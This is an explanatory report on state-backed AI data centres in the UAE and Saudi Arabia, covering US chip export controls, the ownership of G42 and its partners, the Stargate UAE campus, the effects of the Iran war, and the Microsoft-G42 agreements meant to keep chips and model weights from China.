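# State-backed AI data centres in the Gulf and the promises made to keep American chips from China

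## Why does a Gulf state's AI company need American permission to buy chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States. The companies in charge are owned by the state or closely tied to it. The main one in Abu Dhabi is G42, whose chair is also the UAE's national security adviser. In Saudi Arabia it is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Both companies rely on chips that American firms design and that the US government can withhold. In exchange for the chips, Gulf companies and governments have promised to keep the hardware, and the computing power it supplies, out of Chinese hands. The US government has to decide how far to rely on those promises, which depends largely on what an outsider can check.

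An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Running the finished model means using those weights to calculate a response to each question. Ordinary processors do this arithmetic far too slowly, so developers wire thousands of AI chips together in one building. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly raised $6 billion in late 2024 to buy 100,000 chips for a single supercomputer. "AI compute" here means the chips together with the data centres that house them.

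Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the design of these chips, and its main rivals are American too. China's Huawei sells an alternative, the Ascend line. A group of American scholars who visited the UAE in late 2024 judged in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that China could not yet match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. Chavez (2025) warned in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that Chinese chips were improving fast, so that advantage may not last. But a Gulf company that buys from Huawei is still exposed to American law. In May 2025 the US government warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could itself breach American export rules and bring criminal penalties, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

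### How the law follows a chip abroad

The agency behind that warning is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rules cover a chip's export from the United States, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer between two parties inside the same foreign country. An Abu Dhabi company may therefore need the US government's permission to sell its servers to another company in the same city.

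The rules also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them, mostly in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or software. For advanced chips, that claim applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept it when it rewrote other parts of the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

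Permission usually takes the form of an export licence. The seller applies, naming the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. These conditions can govern how the recipient runs its business. For example, BIS is willing to license limited chip sales to China under conditions published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. These require the recipient to verify who its customers are, known as "know-your-customer" checks, and to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Some shipments need no application because a standing "licence exception" permits them.

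The destination of the goods partly determines whether a seller needs a licence and which exceptions are available. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners and opens the most exceptions. The D groups cover specific concerns: D:3 is for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in group B, which opened some exceptions, and also in D:3 and D:4, which narrowed or closed others. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the example of a drone subject to missile controls, which an exporter could not send to a UAE defence trade show under the exception for temporary exports.

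The Gulf came under American chip licensing because the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in country group D:4, a category BIS had drawn up with missiles in mind. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those limits. It kept the licence requirement for all of China and took effect in mid-November, as the National Law Review (2023) reported. It also extended the requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, since chips that could not go to China directly might get there through a third country. A Gulf cloud company therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's processors. Emirati officials told the CSIS visitors that they accepted the security case for the controls but resented the classification.

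Since the 2023 changes, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai.

The licence requirement for the Gulf has remained in place through every later change of policy. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, but it still requires a licence for advanced chips unless every recipient is a UAE government body or on a list of approved companies.

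### Two attempts at a general system

Case-by-case licensing works better for occasional shipments than for data centres that take tens of thousands of chips and then want more. In September 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres. The government vets the recipient once, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence each time. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), any data centre outside the D:5 countries could apply, and approval covered only the goods and the address in its entry. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on applications. BIS says the committee considers the level of technology, the data centre's own customers and its compliance plans, among other things.

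Chavez found in October 2025 that none of the four large American projects he studied in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had publicly received the status, although it seemed well suited to the Gulf.

The second attempt was much more ambitious. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster describe as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. Buyers in the top tier, made up of the United States and its closest allies, would have faced few limits, while those in the bottom tier, made up of China and the other arms-embargoed countries, could expect refusal. Most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell in between. Buyers there could still get chips, but the rule capped the total computing power each country could import, with more room for data-centre operators that won validated status. It also introduced controls on the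 unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

The caps never took effect. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler. Chip companies had lobbied against the rule, and allied governments had objected to it. Two days after the announcement, on the day the caps were due to take effect, the United States and the UAE signed a bilateral technology framework.

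A draft of the simpler rule went to other agencies in late February 2026, but the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would write other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Diffusion Rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026.

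For eighteen months the rule was on the books and the government ignored it. This left exporters unsure whether the 2023 test of Chinese ownership still applied, and BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 to say that it did, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) recounts. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained of a further gap in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published that July. In her reading, contract chipmakers' duty to vet their customers had lost the licence requirement that gave it force.

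The larger effect for the Gulf was that each government now negotiates its own terms, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have set the same terms for every country in the middle tier. In return for chips, a government can offer mainly promises about how its companies will behave.

### What the promises are meant to prevent

The danger is called diversion, which covers any way a barred user can benefit from a controlled chip. There are three such ways, and they require quite different precautions.

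The most familiar way to get restricted chips to China is to have a buyer in a permitted country take delivery of servers and ship them on. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) cites an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

Users can also rent a chip without moving it. An engineer in Shenzhen, for example, can open an account with a cloud provider in another country, train a model on its chips over the internet, and download the result. For years this was generally legal, because BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This changed in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters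 to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The new requirement doesn't cover smaller amounts of rented computing power.

The last route is to copy the finished model. If an American company runs its best model in a Gulf data centre to give nearby customers quick answers, the model's weights have to be on the machines there. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A technician or hacker who copies that file has the model, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer used to train it. The Diffusion Rule's control on exporting weights would have applied to some models of this kind, but BIS removed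 that control in November 2026 along with most of the rest of the rule. Protection against copying now depends mainly on the data centre's security and any conditions in a licence or contract.

### Assurance and verification

When a Gulf company tells Washington that none of this is happening, Washington can accept an assurance or insist on verification. An assurance is a promise about how the chips will be held and used, backed mainly by evidence from the side making the promise. Verification is a check whose evidence the checking side obtains or tests for itself. For example, a company's access logs are part of an assurance if the company selects and sends them, but they can be used for verification if an inspector can collect them directly or test whether anyone has altered them.

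Assurances are an old and routine part of export control. One long-standing licence exception, for certain software and technology, requires the exporter to get the recipient's written assurance about re-exports. Such an assurance is often enough for low-stakes goods.

The CSIS visit shows how easily a company's assurance can pass for independent verification. The scholars toured a G42 data centre that Microsoft uses. Representatives of both companies told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the scholars found nothing to contradict this. Microsoft officials added that their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment, but the scholars had only Microsoft's word for it, and Microsoft was G42's investor and business partner. The tour could show them what the racks looked like, but very little about who was using them.

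Verification is also scarce. Kessler testified that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad worldwide, and he asked for money to raise the number to 65. The budget request gave him a reason to stress the shortage, but 25 is still a small number. At least one export control officer works from the UAE. An officer can test whether hardware has moved by counting chips and comparing serial numbers with shipping records. These checks can't show who uses the chips remotely, because the operator holds the customer records, or whether model weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original in place.

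### Why it matters who owns the company

Both Gulf countries have economies often called state-capitalist, in which the government or ruling family owns or directs the leading companies. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Humain, for example. These companies still borrow, compete for customers and take on foreign partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

An outside checker usually needs help from the customs service, company register, police and courts of the country where the goods are, and can rely on them because they normally have no stake in the company's success. German customs officers, for example, would have little reason to help a private German firm hide a shipment of servers. These bodies are less independent of the company where the state owns it or a senior official chairs it. This does not prove bad faith, but a letter from the ministry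 and a letter from the company may reflect the same decision, so the second adds less assurance than it would elsewhere. BIS appears to distinguish between a government and the companies it owns, since its July 2026 approval of UAE government agencies does not cover government-owned corporations.

State ownership can also help with compliance. A government that controls its leading AI company can order it to drop Chinese suppliers and absorb the loss. Few governments could do that to a private firm. One top Emirati official told the CSIS group that, in sensitive technology, decoupling from China "must be done", and others acknowledged that it could hurt Emirati companies. If the leadership means it, compliance could be quick and thorough. But the leadership could also reverse the order without telling anyone, and Washington might not find out if the checks relied on the company's own records.

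## What is the UAE building, who owns it, and how much of it exists?

The Abu Dhabi company G42 is leading the construction of a campus of data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Only a small part of it is under construction so far. G42 and MGX, an AI investment company founded in 2024, answer largely to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs both. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president.

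### Who owns the companies

G42 is a holding group that works through subsidiaries. Core42 sells cloud services and AI computing, while Khazna builds data centres and leases them to other companies, including Microsoft.

G42's shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Outsiders can't work out the full split. Mubadala got its stake in 2020 in exchange for two technology companies, including Khazna, and did not disclose the stake's size, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

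Until 2025, G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna Data Centers and the state-owned telecoms company e&, formerly Etisalat, owned the other 40 per cent. G42 then took over e&'s share in a $2.2 billion deal, and MGX and Silver Lake became minority investors, as DatacenterDynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers* reported. G42 is still the majority shareholder. Khazna did not say how much the two new investors own, according to EnterpriseAM's *UAE's e& sells Khazna stake for USD 2.2 bn*.

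The sale removed an owner with ties to Huawei. CSIS noted that e& had agreed in February 2024 to work with the Chinese company on energy-efficient networks, including those in data centres. But e& remains a major tenant of Khazna and helps to supply its network connections.

MGX has several interests in the project. Mubadala, G42 and a state council on AI founded it, so G42 helped create an investor in its own subsidiary. MGX was also one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States, and OpenAI is the intended user of the first cluster in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon has another link to OpenAI through Judan, a $237 billion financial holding company that he heads. In March 2026 Judan was buying a majority of Alpha Wave Global, an American investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Judan buys major stake in US AI investor*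 (2026).

G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake in the company to American firms so that it can keep its access to chips after April 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Emirati officials have reportedly promised Washington something similar. A sale would give the US government more direct authority over G42, although the company's Gulf data centres would still be in the UAE.

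### The campus and its first cluster

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The planned campus was a single 10-square-mile site with nuclear, solar and gas power.

Builders describe data centres by the power they can draw, because this limits how many chips they can run. Khazna put the UAE's total data-centre capacity at 429 megawatts in 2024 and expected it to reach 850 megawatts by 2029. The full campus alone would have almost six times that 2029 capacity. Electricity could become a constraint. CSIS used a PwC forecast that the country would have 5.4 gigawatts of spare generating capacity in 2030, and the full campus would take nearly all of it.

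The first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE, at a reported cost of $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to a G42 press release (2025). Nvidia is to supply the chips. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first 200 megawatts, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres using satellite images and company disclosures, thinks the chips will probably belong to G42 (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*). If so, G42 would own the hardware and its American partners would run it, so anyone checking where the chips are and who is using them would need records from at least two companies.

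The backers have announced a 5-gigawatt campus, but construction has started only on Stargate UAE, and only its first phase is visible. Epoch AI saw workers clearing land for two buildings in June 2025. By November 2025 both were partly built, and there was no clear sign of work on others. Together the two buildings would supply the 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

Epoch AI's entry, last updated on 23 November 2026, listed no power in use at the site and no chips running. Epoch's latest high-resolution image was a year old by then, which weakens this evidence. Epoch projected that the first two buildings would be operating in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The 2028 date assumes that builders start eight more buildings and put them up about as quickly as the first two.

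Other sources give a similar date for the first phase. In the Saudi business press, Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that work on the campus continued through the war, with measures to protect the workers. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. Officials have been less consistent about the size of the first phase, quoting figures of up to 500 megawatts during 2026.

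The chips are harder to trace than the buildings. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, and as many for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cites the Emirati ambassador in Washington as saying that the first batch of chips under the 2025 US–UAE agreement reached the UAE in May 2026. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found that G42 had received only this batch before July, and that nobody had published the number of chips in it. G42 has been on the approved list since July, so announcements of new licences will no longer give outsiders even an upper limit on how many chips it receives.

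The UAE already had access to advanced American chips before these. In late 2024, the US government had reportedly approved exports to a Microsoft-operated data centre there, under terms described in the next section. G42 and Khazna were then building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. Khazna promised to deliver the largest, in the emirate of Ajman, within 15 to 18 months. Epoch AI reports that it is more than a year late and due in December 2026.

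G42 also owns computing capacity in the United States, where it has built up four times as much as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

### How many chips the power could run

The CSIS scholars reported that Microsoft's two smaller sites would each hold the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip in wide use at the time, and that the Ajman site would hold 50,000 to 60,000. Dividing each site's power by its number of chips gives roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, a simple ratio for converting megawatts into chips. An H100 uses only about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the other processors in the server, the network and the cooling.

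Estimates for newer chips are similar. The research firm TrendForce expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to power about 100,000 chips, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), gives a similar ratio for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which is already running.

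| Site or shipment | Power | Chips | Power per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each smaller Microsoft site, UAE | 30 MW | 15,000 H100 | 2.0 kW | CSIS |
| Microsoft site, Ajman | 100 MW | 50,000–60,000 H100 | 1.7–2.0 kW | CSIS |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 100,000 GB300 | 2.0 kW | The Times of Israel |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | over 200 MW | 100,000 GB200 | just over 2.0 kW | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
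| G42's 2025 authorisation | 100 MW | 35,000 Blackwell | 2.9 kW | Just Security |

At 2 kilowatts a chip, the 5-gigawatt campus would run 2.5 million chips. The May 2025 agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 a year, so filling the campus would take five years of the full allowance. At 2.9 kilowatts a chip, the highest figure in the table, the campus would hold about 1.75 million chips and take three and a half years to fill.

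The calculation assumes that every megawatt goes to AI chips, that every imported chip goes to this campus, and that power per chip stays about the same. It also leaves out replacements. Operators replace AI servers every three to six years, so some of the first year's chips could be due for retirement before the last ones arrive. Retired chips still work, so anyone tracking the chips also needs to know where the retired ones go.

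G42 was to get 20 per cent of the allowance, or 100,000 chips a year, which is enough for about 200 megawatts, the size of the first phase. At that rate G42 would need 25 years to fill the campus by itself, so the plan depended on American companies bringing most of the chips. The 35,000 chips that G42 was authorised to buy in 2025 would fill at most half of the first phase.

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, since each generation does more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the first 200 megawatts at 253,000 "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. If the buildings hold 100,000 chips, each does the work of about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt. That is about eight times the computing power for five times the electricity,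 which implies that it expects more efficient chips in the later buildings.

The campus is so large that even a small error in an inventory could be serious. If inspectors could find 99 per cent of 2.5 million chips, 25,000 would still be unaccounted for. If each chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, those 25,000 would have slightly more computing power than CSIS expected of the whole Ajman data centre.

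### What the Iran war has changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and data centres were among its early targets. In March its drones hit two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The strikes disrupted banking and payments across the region, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites it regarded as military targets, including facilities of Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

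In September Amazon announced that it could not recover customers' data held only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's Bahrain region was also effectively offline.

Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but there are no reports of a strike on it. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and included a map of where it was supposedly being built. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

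Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single campus. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase is likely to go ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

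The war has also weakened the commercial case for building in the Gulf, which rested mainly on speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found little overall difference in the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE and the United States, but its model left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that, before the war, a project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. They estimated that this and other differences made the Emirati data centre worth about 3.5 per cent more over a twelve-year life.

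Delay is expensive because chips make up most of the cost and go out of date quickly, and because a full 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay would cost an American site about $350 million. They then modelled a short war in the Gulf, with a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction and other non-computer costs, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. The UAE's advantage disappeared, and its data centre was worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and a 20 per cent rise in non-computer costs, the gap grew to 7.8 per cent.

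The paper calls these estimates highly uncertain, and the insurance figure looks low. It also cites a wartime quote of $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5 per cent, which is ten times the rate in the short-war case. On Epoch AI's cost estimates, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, so full cover at that rate would cost $190 million a year, roughly a month's revenue. An owner might insure only part of the site, and prices may fall from their wartime peak. Even so, a private investor would notice the difference, while a state that wants the campus for strategic reasons may be more willing to accept the extra cost.

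War damage also makes it harder to keep an inventory of chips. If an inspector finds fewer chips than the shipping records show after a missile strike, destruction is a plausible explanation for almost any shortfall. A damaged hall may be unsafe to enter for weeks, and fire can make serial numbers unreadable. Amazon took about six months to establish that the data in its UAE zone was beyond recovery, even though its customers were waiting for the answer. Counting the surviving hardware could easily take longer, because no customer is asking for a count.

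A dishonest operator could use the confusion to write off chips it had sold. More likely, an honest operator would lose track of some, for instance because staff moved working servers to another building in a hurry and did not update the records. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, doubt about 5 per cent means 5,000 that might be scrap or might be running somewhere else.

An inspector's ability to clear up this doubt depends mostly on the records made before the strike. A recent, independently checked list would at least show which chips were in the damaged hall. The operator could also keep the wreckage until an inspector had matched the remains to the list. An insurer would have its own reason to examine a claim for lost chips, but a state-owned company that bears its own losses would make no such claim.

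The new design could make the chips harder to track even if Iran never hits the site. Spreading the campus across the country would mean more places to inspect and more servers and spare parts moving between them. Satellite images, which supply much of what outsiders know about Stargate UAE, show very little of an underground hall. The Emirati government also has a good reason to keep the new locations secret, and it would probably be least willing to admit American inspectors to the mountain sites that hold its military's data.

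## What did Microsoft and G42 promise, and who is bound?

G42 made its first promises about China to the US government in 2023, and neither side has published them. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a separate contract, which binds the two companies to each other. Later that year the Commerce Department began licensing chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, on conditions that Microsoft must meet under American law.

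### The 2023 understanding

Huawei supplied G42's technology infrastructure for years. According to Fortune (2023), the New York Times reported in November 2023 that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to drop Huawei and other Chinese partners, and that the CIA had produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

By then the two sides had been talking for months. Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China* that BIS had approached the UAE in the summer of 2023 with the National Security Council's backing. American officials told G42's executives to choose between the United States and China. Xiao, Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's ambassador in Washington and G42's general counsel took part in the talks. G42 agreed to cut back its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". In return,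 one of Bloomberg's sources said, G42 was assured of continued access to American AI technology, including Nvidia's chips.

The most obvious punitive measure was the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. American officials discussed putting G42 on it but decided to try persuasion first, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided*. The State Department had warned that listing G42 would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE. A G42 spokesman told Bloomberg that nobody had threatened sanctions during the talks. That may be true, but G42 would have known that the alternative was being listed.

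The Journal's investigation, published in July 2026, revealed some of the terms. In Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2023, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, delivered the message about choosing sides. When Sheikh Tahnoon visited the United States in June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he accepted. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, another summary of the investigation, also says he agreed to outside compliance checks. Neither account names an auditor or gives any findings.

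Estevez was satisfied after a second trip that G42 was keeping its word, but others in the administration were not, and the White House asked the CIA for an assessment. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. Xiao told him that Americans could have access to G42's data centres and employees. For more than six months, whenever American intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon mentioned it informally to Xiao or to Emirati officials, and the problem soon disappeared.

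This method provided verification as well as assurance, but once a company learns what American intelligence has noticed, it can fix the problem or hide it better, and an outsider may struggle to tell which it has done. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* describes how Gannon's job grew from collecting intelligence to telling the Emiratis what changes Washington expected. An officer in that position is partly assessing the results of his own advice.

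### The investment and the assurance agreement

G42 began to announce the break publicly in December 2023, when Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List. A month later G42's investment arm said it had sold all its holdings in China, and Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

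On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. G42 executives told the CSIS scholars that they had originally wanted only a partnership with Microsoft, not its money. The stake gave Microsoft inside information about G42, though a director sees strategy papers and accounts rather than records of who is using a server.

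The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, though no government appears to be a party to it. In its announcement, Microsoft described the agreement as "between G42 and Microsoft", developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft also referred there to assurances to both governments through a "binding agreement", which helps explain why some later coverage, including the article in The Next Web, described it as an agreement with the governments. In November 2025 Microsoft called it a "binding framework between two private companies".

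Smith and other Microsoft executives told Reuters in May 2024 that the contract requires each company to give security assurances to its own home government (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today). At the time, no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology.

Microsoft therefore answers to Washington, and G42 answers to Abu Dhabi, where its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the national security adviser. On the UAE's side, he is in effect both giving the assurance and receiving it. Under this contract, Washington learns about G42's conduct mainly from Microsoft.

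The companies have not published the text. Microsoft says that it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and know-your-customer checks. Some of the terms have come out through interviews and press reports:

- G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it.
- G42 must comply with American rules as they change.
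- G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces, according to reporting cited by CSIS.
- Microsoft can audit how G42 uses the technology, according to The Next Web.

These descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreement, including how often Microsoft carries out audits, whether the US government sees the results, and how G42 should treat a customer in Singapore whose parent company is Chinese. Microsoft says it consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response, so some people outside the two companies know more about it than the public does.

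### What happens if G42 breaks the contract

Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on the UAE's courts. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could seek to seize G42's assets in many other countries. G42 has substantial assets abroad, including a large amount of computing capacity in the United States.

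This remedy is weak because it belongs to Microsoft. Reuters' account mentions no right for the US government to bring a claim, and any money would presumably go to Microsoft. To use the remedy, Microsoft would have to accuse a company that it partly owns, that builds its data centres in the UAE and whose board includes Microsoft's president. Commercial arbitration is also usually confidential, so the public might never hear of a breach. The size of the penalties is secret too.

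Microsoft has its own reasons to be strict. It needs export licences for its business in the UAE, and its much larger business at home depends on good relations with Washington. A scandal involving Chinese access to its chips would probably harm it more than a quarrel with G42. It therefore has a strong incentive to prevent a serious breach, but a weaker one to report a minor breach that nobody else has noticed.

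### Why the second phase alarmed Congress

On the day of the announcement, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the deal did not authorise the transfer of AI models or chips. Within weeks, congressional staff learned from briefings that Microsoft and G42 were discussing a further agreement that could include advanced chips, according to Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024). Smith confirmed the talks and told Reuters that a second phase could also involve exporting model weights, but he gave no firm date for it.

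Raimondo's statement was accurate, since the April deal authorised no exports. But the statement described only the first phase, and the safeguards mattered most for the second.

Weights were harder to protect, for technical and legal reasons. A computer can store a model's weights in encrypted form, but in 2024 it had to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief with access to the machine could copy them then. Smith thought practical ways to keep weights encrypted during use were at least a year away. In the meantime, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with tighter limits on who could enter.

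In May 2024 exporters needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, but no American regulation restricted the export of AI models. The Commerce Department could hold up the whole second phase by refusing to license the chips. Once the chips had arrived, the private contract and any conditions on the chip licence would have been the main protection for the model weights. Arbitration is a poor remedy for stolen weights, because a tribunal can order G42 to pay but can't make a Chinese laboratory delete its copy.

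Microsoft executives told Reuters that the companies might also seek to take the same technologies beyond the UAE, to markets such as Turkey and Egypt. A contract between an American and an Emirati company would then have had to protect American technology in countries whose governments had no part in the contract.

### Objections in Congress and the White House's defence

Some lawmakers doubted G42 itself. Gallagher's committee reviewed documents on the company before the investment. Its *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that Xiao ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military. The letter also cited G42's dealings with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both under American restrictions. G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military-industrial complex.

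Others objected that two companies were settling a question of national security in private. A Republican aide told Politico that the Commerce Department had presented the deal as purely commercial, while Microsoft had called it Raimondo's brainchild. A senior official said the White House encouraged American firms to look for opportunities in the UAE but did not vet the terms of particular contracts. If the department and the White House described their roles accurately, no part of the government had taken responsibility for the whole contract. The department replied that its authority covered only export controls, and that several departments would review any future chip exports.

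The aide also feared that Raimondo had already promised G42 its licences, but a Commerce Department staffer flatly denied this. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would use the Export Control Reform Act to review every licence connected with the deal.

Congress was divided. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the China committee, said he had complete confidence in the administration's checks, and Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, backed such deals as long as they protected American intellectual property.

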